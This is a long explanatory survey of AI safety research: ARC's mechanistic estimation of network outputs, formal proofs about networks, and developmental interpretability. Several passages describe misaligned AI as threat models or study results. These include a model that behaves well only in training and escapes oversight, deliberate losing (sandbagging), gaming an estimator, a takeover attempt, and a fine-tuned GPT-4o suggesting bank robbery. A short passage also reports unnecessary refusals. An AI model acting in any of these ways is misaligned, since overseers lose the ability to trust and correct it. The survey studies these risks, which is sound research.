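Checking the wedges one by one does not work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. An explanation that checked them all would soon accumulate more bits of surprise than the weights contain, and would take more computation than sampling.

The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. The researchers found approximate symmetries that let them treat many regions alike. Their estimates are about as efficient as sampling, and they think they "more-or-less" fully understand the network, though they are less sure than before. They learned enough to build a network by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

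The largest of the three has 432 weights and 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers looked for features in it, as other interpretability researchers would. They found one neuron that approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and others that combine with it to track the largest number excluding one particular entry. This is a sensible way to do the task, because leaving out an entry lowers the maximum only if that entry was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. The researchers built a 22-neuron network on this plan, and it was right 99% of the time.

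The network is still not explained by the centre's tests, though many papers would present it as explained at this point. The analysis covers five of the 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 have dense connections. The researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to those in their own design, and the approximations get worse for the more complicated neurons. Most importantly, they could not use what they knew to produce an estimate of the 95.3% that was competitive with sampling, and they would call such an estimate a major research breakthrough. Similarly, researchers can often describe a circuit in a language model convincingly without being able to calculate how often it fails.

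### Following a distribution through the layers

The centre does not expect to analyse large networks by hand. Its main automatic method, cumulant propagation, starts with a summary of the input distribution and calculates the corresponding summary for each layer in turn, without running the network on any particular input. These summaries consist of cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances (how much two quantities vary together). Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve.

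A tiny circuit shows why averages are not enough. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be fair coin flips, and let the circuit output 1 when "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true. Each half is true a quarter of the time, so multiplying the averages gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But the halves share x₂. Its variance is 1/4, and x₁ and x₃ are each true half the time, so the covariance of the halves is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16. Adding this gives

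1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8,

which is correct, because the circuit outputs 1 only when all three coins come up heads.

Multiplying by a weight matrix transforms the cumulants by a simple rule. The function that turns negative numbers into zero is harder to handle, so the method replaces it with a polynomial that fits well where the activations are likely to fall. The method keeps cumulants up to a maximum order K. A higher K usually gives a better estimate in a wide network but takes more computation.

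In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tried this on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks without attention, whose weights were random, as they are before training. For a network with a fixed number of layers and n neurons in each, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reduce the squared error to about ε². The team proved that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough, a factor of n faster. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the experiments used the standard one.

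At a width of 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised the code.

Its results on rare events matter more for safety. The team changed the last step so that the average output became the probability of crossing a threshold, then gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 samples take. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the true probability falls below one in 5,695. The new method had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower, around one in 570,000, and beat every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than one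 in 5,695. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of one in 570,000 by testing alone would take about 1.7 million tests without a failure.

But all of this is for untrained networks, which do nothing useful. In a random network, the higher-order cumulants are small enough to ignore. Training can make particular ones important, and the method cannot identify which. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation after every step of training so that it always identifies the cumulants that matter. The centre expects this to be much more difficult. It has reported substantial progress, but not a solution, for a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations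 of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes the centre's other successes, which concern random logic formulas, random matrices and similar problems that also have no learned parameters.

### The contest

Christiano and colleagues hoped outsiders could improve on the method, especially for deep networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invited anyone to estimate the average outputs of random networks within a fixed amount of computation. Contestants could use any technique, including sampling, but the centre strongly expected the best one to use no sampling.

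In the warm-up round, on networks with eight hidden layers, the leading entries seemed to support this, since most were variants of the centre's own method with learned corrections. Phase 1 raised the number of layers to 32, and the best methods then tended to be variations on sampling, according to *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), a notice from AIcrowd, the company that ran the contest. For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

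A contestant's survey of the published entries, *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), gives some idea of what went wrong. The gain from the centre's third-order method shrank from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32, where the method was also unstable. A version limited to the first two orders had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Small errors in the estimated averages built up from layer to layer. One strong group of entries replaced random inputs with 66,048 carefully spaced directions. Several teams used the layer-by-layer calculation to support sampling, either to decide where samples would be most useful or to cancel some of their noise. The survey covers only entries whose makers described them, and the teams at the very top of the leaderboard published nothing.

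These results don't refute the matching sampling principle, which is a conjecture about the best possible estimator, not existing ones. Wu and colleagues had already listed very deep random networks as an open problem. But the results do count against the centre's expectations, because random networks were supposed to be the easy case, and the known mechanistic methods did worse than sampling at 32 layers, which is not especially deep by modern standards.

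### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), who returned to lead the centre that year, estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Most of those methods shape a model's behaviour by rewarding and penalising what developers can observe. A capable model might learn to avoid penalties, and its behaviour would then look the same as good behaviour until it had a chance to escape oversight. Christiano considers the centre's programme the most promising single backup plan.

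The programme depends on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Mathematicians and physicists have nearly always eventually explained surprising simulations and patterns in the prime numbers well enough for their calculations to agree with what they see. Christiano thinks that trained networks are more complicated than these cases but not fundamentally different, and that this bet is very likely to be right.

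The riskier bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians both found and explained their phenomena by hand, whereas training finds far more complex ones automatically. If explanations could also be found automatically, finding them might take about as much computation as training. Christiano gives this bet less than even odds, and gives the centre about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. On these figures, the next few years of work would lower the risk of an AI takeover only slightly, say from 20% to 19.6%. Christiano argues that few projects of this size would lower it as much, and that if this one fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

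Success would change how developers train models. Ordinary training measures loss on examples, so it cannot distinguish two models that behave identically on all of them, even if one tells the truth only when it appears to be in training. A loss calculated from an explanation could also depend on what the model would do in situations its developers cannot stage. Winer describes a plan in which software would detect new structure as training adds it to the network, and convert that structure into advice for the estimator. The estimator would calculate the probability of a catastrophe, and training would then lower that probability, while an adversary could search for the kinds of input that raise it. The model might then learn to avoid a catastrophe that never occurred in training.

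Wu and colleagues have tried training a network on calculated estimates of its loss instead of samples, at a very small scale. They used a random network of width 16 as a teacher and trained a student of width 8 to imitate it. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

### Objections and replies

The 432-weight network is some evidence against the second bet. Training produced it easily, but researchers who put substantial effort into explaining it still cannot. The centre can fairly reply that the researchers worked mostly by hand, while the bet is about automatic search. But no automatic search has succeeded either, and Christiano acknowledges that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be "a huge milestone".

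Some readers of Christiano's post doubted that a number nobody can interpret would reveal a model's aims. Christiano replied that the word "trying" would never appear in the output. If a chess program had learned to lose certain games on purpose, the estimator would give it a lower chance of winning them, because the calculation would have to include whatever made it lose. The estimator could also give the probability that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong, and that probability should rise sharply when a model starts a takeover attempt.

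This works only for harms that an investigation would uncover. One commenter raised a more basic objection, that whether an action is aligned depends on what people wanted, the context and the effects, none of which the weights determine. Christiano accepts part of this. For now the centre studies quantities with exact definitions. Christiano has ideas about how to refer to hidden facts through the observations they cause, but calls them far from a complete story. A deployer would therefore still have to say what counts as a catastrophe. The programme also needs a usable description of the inputs a model will receive, and inputs from real users are not numbers drawn from a normal distribution.

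Another commenter asked why a model would not learn to game the estimator, as it might game a test. Christiano answered that a model can control how it behaves on training inputs, but a mechanistic loss also penalises how it would behave on other inputs. This answer is sound if the estimate stays accurate while the model is trained against it. Winer's plan therefore calls for an estimator that can withstand an adversary, but so far nobody has one that works on an ordinary trained network.

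The vagueness of "mechanistic" is a problem for the research because neither people nor AI systems can search efficiently for something without a definition. The centre spent about six months on a possible substitute. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N for N samples, so the squared errors for N = 1, 2, 3, … have an infinite sum. The researchers conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator that does slightly better, so that its squared errors have a finite sum. This property is purely formal, so anyone could then have looked for estimators that have it. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on 4 December, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample that disproves a close relative of the conjecture and makes the conjecture itself very likely false.

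The result is still consistent with the matching sampling principle, which only requires doing as well as sampling, but the team says it slightly lowered their confidence in the programme as a whole. They also call the work, which took about a person-year, a strategic mistake, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon be able to solve such a problem for them. They have since moved effort to conceptual questions, which AI systems are less able to take over.

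Someone deciding whether to deploy a network may have to trust an explanation that nobody can verify, because the centre does not require that anyone be able to. If the explaining procedure tracked the training and recorded that the weights were unusual, the estimator may have to rely on that record without checking it. The centre argues that accuracy on average over many training runs is assurance enough. That might satisfy a developer who had observed many such runs. It would be much less reassuring to a regulator with one network to approve, who would have to accept an unreadable explanation and an estimate with no guaranteed margin of error for that network. A mathematical proof would provide the guarantee, if anyone could produce one for a network of useful size.

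## The case for mathematical proof

A proof about a network covers every input that its assumptions allow, including inputs nobody thought to test. Supporters think that a high-stakes system needs such a guarantee. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already have to meet exceptionally strict standards, and argue that AI systems on which as much depends should meet standards at least as strict. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought failures below 0.4% per decade.

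A guarantee for a network may not require a theory of how that network works. Some proofs depend on an explanation of the network's mechanism. Others work without explaining the network, but they require someone to understand the task or the network's surroundings well enough to specify them exactly.

### Shortening a proof with an explanation

If a network has few enough possible inputs, running it on all of them proves how accurate it is. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how far an explanation of how a network works could shorten such a proof. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with one attention head and no other blocks, to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and the models got 99.92% of them right on average.

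The team reverse engineered one model and confirmed that the others worked the same way. The attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives, relative to the other numbers, by about 3.4. If the input is 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 therefore gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53%, of the attention, which is just enough for the model to output 50. If the other three numbers were 40s, the 50 would get practically all of the attention.

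This structure makes most of the 16.8 million checks unnecessary. Because attention takes a weighted average, the result for a complicated input follows from the results for simpler ones. Take the input 50, 12, 31, 7. If the model correctly picks 50 for every simpler input built from the same numbers, such as 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 31, 31, 7, then it must also pick 50 for the original. A proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used more or less of the mechanism, and these four show the pattern:

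| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use much more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantee falls from one row to the next because a proof has to assume the worst case for anything it leaves out, not because the models get worse. In effect, these proofs replace whatever they omit with the most damaging value possible, rather than the neutral value used in ordinary ablation.

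The trick in the last row shows how an explanation helps. Suppose one part of a calculation adds a number y and another part subtracts it, so the total is always 0. A proof that saves time by finding the worst case for each part separately might use y = 0 for the first and y = 10 for the second, which gives a total as low as −10. If we know that the second part depends mainly on y, we can move that dependence into the first part, where the two terms cancel and the error disappears. This trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

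The team could not eliminate every false alarm. The matrix that determines where the model attends consists almost entirely of one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, and keeping only that pattern does little harm. But the matrix is a product of several smaller ones, which the team wanted to avoid multiplying out. When they simplified each smaller matrix separately, every error was small, but the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

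In the real network the errors mostly don't build up, but nobody could show why without doing the multiplication. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation to find. That would be a serious obstacle for large networks, where errors can compound across many layers. These models had only one layer. Still, where the single pattern described a model more faithfully, a proof of the same length gave a tighter guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, and researchers have since applied such proofs to networks that learned group operations.

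One way around the noise is to accept a mechanistic estimate instead of a worst-case guarantee, as the Alignment Research Center, which funded this work, now does. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes borrowing a method from physics. Physicists use a set of techniques called renormalisation to predict how a large system behaves without following every particle. They average out the fine detail, adjust the coarser description so that it still gives the right large-scale results, and work out which details matter as the scale changes. A version for networks might put a limit on how much harm the discarded detail can do.

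The difficulty is that networks have no agreed equivalent of scale in physics, which usually means distance or energy. Greenspan and colleagues suggest candidates such as the length of a stretch of text, or the amount of noise at each step of an image generator. They don't claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense, and they offer a research agenda, not yet a bound that would repair the proofs of Gross and colleagues.

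### Collision avoidance

The best-known proofs about networks built for practical use concern a system that warns aircraft of collisions. An early version for drones, ACAS Xu, looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers. Engineers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in under three megabytes. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

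Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved properties of these networks by searching for inputs that would violate them. If no such input exists, the property holds. Each of a network's 300 neurons either passes its value on or outputs zero. Fixing which of the two each neuron does turns the network into a set of linear equations and inequalities that a standard algorithm can search quickly. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by temporarily allowing neuron outputs that violate the rule, correcting them one at a time, and splitting the problem into two cases only when a neuron keeps needing correction. Often, it had to split on only about a tenth of the neurons.

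The team proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. Another property took about 110 hours of computing to prove for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. In one network the search found an input on which the advice disagreed with the original table, so the developers planned to retrain it. The proofs were not fully reliable, because the program used ordinary rounded arithmetic. Katz and colleagues could also show that small changes to a chosen input would not alter the advice, but they could prove this for all inputs at once only on small networks.

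They also proved that exact verification of such networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution, here an input that breaks the rule, is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Until recently, the Exponential Time Hypothesis was a further reason for pessimism. It held that 3-SAT, a logic problem that is also NP-complete, takes exponential time to solve, and researchers can translate 3-SAT problems into questions about networks. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Exact verification might therefore take less than exponential time. But the refutation doesn't supply a fast verifier, and a running time that grows more slowly than an exponential can still be far too long for a network with billions of weights.

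*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex, an exact method, to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center used a simpler method for collision avoidance. They trained networks to imitate a table of correct advice, ran them on every entry, and stored the entries the networks got wrong in a much smaller table. In use, the system checks the small table first and runs the network only if the situation isn't listed there. Even with a poor network, the system gives the right advice for every entry, but the list of exceptions is longer.

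They built one system for turns and another for climbs and descents:

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and exceptions together | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A purely table-based system needs at least 4 GiB, so both should fit on current aircraft hardware. In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to put a limit on how much worse a network might do on unseen inputs, but concedes that statistical limits are usually too loose for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that their system has no unseen inputs, so this gap is exactly zero. They also argue that checking every entry meets the agency's objectives for verifying a network against its requirements. This is the team's own reading of the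 guidance, not a certificate from the agency.

The guarantee covers only the points in the table, but an aircraft can be anywhere between them, and the system rounds its position and speed to the nearest point. An earlier version of the idea proved agreement over continuous regions, but only with both aircraft at fixed speeds and at a single value of the time to closest approach. The 2026 system for turns also fixes both speeds, at 200 feet per second. A real product would be considerably larger, because a table for the full range of conditions would have about 1.2 billion entries for each part of the system.

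Nobody had to understand these networks, because a complete table of correct answers already existed and someone could check every line. There is no such table for a language model, and even if there were, the model has too many possible inputs to check.

### Keeping the network opaque

Dalrymple and colleagues want to keep the opaque network but replace the table with something more general. In their design, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then has to prove that the system or its output meets the specification according to the world model, or at least derive a sound upper limit on the probability of harm under that model.

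One proposed example is a system that screens genetic sequences before a laboratory makes them. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease, and the specification would rule out sequences that could help produce a pathogen. For each sequence, the verifier would check that the risk stays below a conservative limit. This check wouldn't depend on how the network reached its result, just as a teacher can check a student's solution to an equation by substituting it, however the student found it.

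The design requires people to understand a great deal about the world instead of about the network. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may often be easier, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Human behaviour is harder to model, so they suggest describing a set of things people might do and requiring the proof to hold for each of them.

An error in the world model weakens the guarantee in a way that one can calculate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps will hold in reality with probability at least

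(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 100,000 and there are 10,000 steps, this comes to about 90%. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the system while it runs and handing control to a simpler backup when events stop matching the model. Some people object that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Writing the assumptions down is useful, but it doesn't make ε small.

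### Who can define harm?

The main objection to this approach is that nobody can write the specification for an open-ended assistant. Dalrymple and colleagues raise it themselves, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would require reading beliefs out of the network, the interpretability problem that the design was meant to avoid.

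A simpler stand-in for harm may work until a capable system optimises against it. Learning the specification from human choices also has problems, because even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data fit several different sets of preferences, and the learned specification is usually another opaque network.

Specifications can be wrong even for a narrow task. Katz and colleagues tested a property requiring that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. It failed for 35 of the 36 networks they tried. The developers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the mistake was in the specification.

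The opposite mistake, a valid certificate for the wrong property, is more dangerous. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, tested small networks that work out from brain signals which movement a person is imagining. The certificate was of a common type:

change in output ≤ L × change in input,

where L is a ceiling on how strongly the network can amplify a change. An attacker who made small, carefully chosen changes to the signals reduced one network's accuracy by 25.7%, yet the certificate remained valid for all nine people tested. There is no contradiction. If L is 100 and the input changes by 0.25, the certificate allows the output scores to move by 25, but a move of 1 might be enough to change the answer. A certificate that compared the possible movement with the gap between the two highest scores would have addressed correctness. The mathematics was sound, and anyone who read the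 certificate as a promise of correct answers would still have been misled.

Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies, the most convincing of which is that many useful specifications are much narrower than "do no harm". Engineers could aim for a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. Specifying the whole system instead of the network inside it can also help. Engineers can formally define a collision, even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognise every pedestrian in a camera image. They can also make a specification deliberately too strict, so that it rules out some safe behaviour along with everything dangerous.

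Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't special to theirs. This reply is less convincing, because developers can train and test a chatbot with human judges who recognise harmful advice without defining it. Such judgements are inconsistent and cover only the cases the judges see, but relying on them avoids the risk of proving that a system meets a mistaken definition. Dalrymple and colleagues can fairly answer that outsiders can inspect and dispute a written definition much more easily than a panel's intuitions.

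### Cheaper proofs

The old practical objection to proof was that it took too much work. In HACMS, an American military research programme, mathematically verified software components withstood sustained attack by expert hackers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the work of writing proofs scaled poorly with the size of the software. AI may change this by writing the proofs, which are far easier to check than to find. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code. People would have to understand only those lines, even if they couldn't understand the AI system or its proof.

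AI systems can already produce difficult proofs in this form, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a computer-checked proof. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple adds that a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has put £59 million into testing such ideas in a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple launched it in 2024, hoping to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verifying "gatekeeper". The programme has since dropped that goal. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), its new director's revised plan, says that AI advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA cancelled a strand on training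 specialised AI and moved its £18 million into tools that let AI agents write and check proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids.

The programme runs until the end of 2027 and now concentrates on cybersecurity. Its teams work in eight-week sprints so that they can keep raising their aims, as ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* explains. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from software that confines AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Most of the proofs will therefore be about ordinary programs, some of them written by AI or built to confine it, not the networks themselves.

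The plan still uses neural networks, mainly as controllers for physical systems. An AI system would look for a compact mathematical certificate whose existence implies that a controller is safe. The traditional example is a Lyapunov function, which is like a measure of height in a valley. If every move the controller makes takes the system downhill, the system must settle at the bottom. Checking such a function is much easier than finding one, which can be very hard.

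If proofs were easier to produce, it would be practical to demand guarantees for much more of the software around a network. The benefit for the network itself is less certain. An AI system can search for a short proof far longer than a person can, but it won't find one if the noise inside the network has no short explanation. As Ammann acknowledges, when machines write and check more of the proof, trust depends more on the specification and the assumptions, which people still have to judge.

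## The case for understanding the training process

Most attempts to explain, predict or verify a network begin after its training has ended. Some researchers think a finished network is easier to understand if you know how it formed, and they want to use that knowledge to prevent bad traits instead of finding them afterwards. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare current practice to leaving a mistake made during filming to be fixed in post-production. One of their examples is OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which mostly drew white men when users asked for a "CEO". OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the bias in the network.

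Studying only the finished network can also mislead researchers about which of its parts matter. Biderman and colleagues recount that neurons that respond to a single category, which once looked like a promising way to interpret networks, turned out to harm performance, and that later work explained them as leftovers from an early stage of training.

### Simple and complex solutions

Developmental interpretability is the study of how a network's internal structure forms during training. Much of its mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different weight settings give the same behaviour.

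Suppose two weights, u and v, affect a network's output only through their sum, which should be zero. The loss is (u + v)², so raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change it. If we plot u against v, the settings with a loss below some small value ε form a diagonal strip with an area proportional to √ε. If each weight had to be zero separately, the loss would be u² + v², and the settings would form a disc with an area proportional to ε. Dividing ε by 100 would therefore divide the strip's area by 10 and the disc's area by 100.

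Near a solution, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. It is 1/2 for the strip and 1 for the disc. The learning coefficient measures how tightly the data constrain the weights, and researchers also treat it as a measure of a solution's complexity. If the data fully constrain all d weights, λ is d/2, and each direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss lowers it by 1/2.

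Watanabe used the coefficient to work out which solution is most probable after n training examples. The calculation belongs to Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. The free energy of the region around a solution is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss and log is the natural logarithm. The region with the lowest free energy has nearly all the probability. Because n grows much faster than log n, a complex solution with a lower loss eventually overtakes a simple one.

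For example, suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one and a learning coefficient 40 lower. Its higher loss adds 0.01n to its free energy, and its lower coefficient takes away 40 log n:

| Training examples | Added by higher loss | Taken away by lower coefficient | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 368 | Simple |
| 43,000 | 430 | 427 | About equal |
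| 100,000 | 1,000 | 461 | Complex |

The change from one solution to the other is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. The complex solution becomes about 22,000 times as probable as the other only about 1,100 examples after the point where the two are equally probable.

Bayesian inference considers all settings of the weights at once, whereas real training moves a single set of weights along one path and may never reach the more probable region. The formula also assumes a large n and a solution at a minimum of the loss, but researchers apply the coefficient to checkpoints (copies of a network saved partway through training), which are usually not at a minimum. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the theory as an analogy. It cites some support for the analogy from small networks,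 where Bayesian inference and ordinary training both switched abruptly between solutions and the estimated coefficient changed at the same time.

### How a small model forms induction heads

Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with about three million weights and two layers of attention. They estimated its learning coefficient throughout training by letting the weights wander near their current values, with a pull towards low loss, and measuring how far the loss rose on average. A small rise means that the weights have plenty of room to move, so the coefficient is low. The team divided the training run wherever the coefficient levelled off, then looked for what the model had learned in each stage:

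| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use word order |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Forms attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Forms induction heads |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

An induction head lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again later. A previous-token head has already marked "Lovelace" as the word that came after "Ada". The induction head finds that mark and predicts "Lovelace".

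Parts of this circuit began to connect during the second stage, before the team could measure any change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Training runs from other random starting points went through similar stages. However, the coefficient fell while the previous-token heads were forming, whereas in the standard theory it rises as a complex solution replaces a simple one. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the model may have become simpler in some way, but nobody has fully explained these falls.

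The timing alone doesn't show that the circuit caused the new ability, and ablating an induction head after training can show only that the finished model needs it. Better evidence comes from an older experiment, recounted by Barez and colleagues, in which researchers built the previous-token head's function into the architecture. One-layer models then learned to use earlier context in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned to do so sooner.

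### Evidence from larger models

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extended the study of the learning coefficient to models with up to 6.9 billion weights, but had no known circuit to compare it with. Ji, Wang and Sun made such a comparison in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), using Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion weights and 154 public checkpoints. They first used interventions to identify 26 components, out of 144, that help the model choose the right closing bracket. Removing the signal that tracks which brackets are open reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random signals of the same size made little difference.

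They then measured how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in each component's weights, and compared this with how much removing the component changes the predictions. Between one checkpoint and the next, changes in the two measures had a median correlation of 0.51. But most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. The median was almost the same, 0.50, when they compared each component's sensitivity with the typical effect of removing a component, rather than the effect of removing that one.

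A measure closer to the learning coefficient counts the directions in which a component's weights are tightly constrained. It was more specific to individual components, but its correlation with changes in the circuit's own components was only 0.09. These components became more important by strengthening directions that were already constrained, so counting the constrained directions did not capture the change. At the final checkpoint, an estimate of the coefficient ranked components in roughly the same order as ablation, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation fell to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets. Ji and colleagues also found that the usual method of estimating the coefficient moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, which casts doubt on some earlier estimates for large models.

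The strongest result at larger scale comes from using the theory to change a network. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) worked on a reward model, which scores answers during the training of a chat assistant. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers. They started from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion weights, and 74,508 pairs of better and worse answers. They tested their model for this bias with a benchmark whose hard questions pair a correct answer with an incorrect one that is longer or more elaborately formatted.

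For every training pair, they estimated a susceptibility, the effect that giving the pair more weight would have on the benchmark loss. They did this by sampling many networks close to the trained one. If the networks that do well on a training pair also tend to do well on the hard questions, then giving that pair more weight should improve performance on those questions:

susceptibility = −covariance(benchmark loss, loss on the training pair relative to the average pair).

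Patterning runs this calculation in reverse. The team first chose the change they wanted, which was a higher loss on the easy questions and a lower loss on the hard ones. They then calculated a weight for every training pair and retrained the model. *Patterning* (2026) had introduced the method with small transformers and artificial tasks.

In the 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the hard questions rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. On the easy ones, where length and formatting favour the correct answer, it fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The same training weights also reduced bias in models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. These results somewhat overstate the gains, because the team used the same benchmark to choose the changes and to measure their effect. On a second benchmark, which the team also used to choose settings, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

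The one large side effect was a 44.1-point drop in accuracy on easy questions where a helpful answer should beat an unnecessary refusal. The team traced most of the drop to a small group of training pairs in which the worse answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this with a further experiment. Conventional interpretability might have found where the finished network represented refusals, but it would not have identified which training pairs to change.

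### Forecasting bad traits

Interpretability across time has a more practical aim than developmental interpretability. Barez and colleagues describe it as a search for knowledge of training that is predictive enough to estimate important properties before training ends, causal enough to show when and why training goes wrong, and precise enough to let developers intervene. Biderman and colleagues propose measuring progress by whether researchers can first predict the result of training, then redirect training while it is under way, and eventually design a procedure that reliably gives a model the properties they want.

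Developers can predict a model's final loss reasonably well from its size and computing budget. Predicting particular behaviours is harder. For example, without training a large model in full, no one can yet reliably tell which passages it will memorise. Biderman and colleagues warn that successful prediction is necessary for understanding but doesn't prove it, because a curve fitted to past training runs can forecast results well without explaining them.

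Researchers have tested this approach on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning (further training) on bad examples from one narrow area makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. The fine-tuned model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

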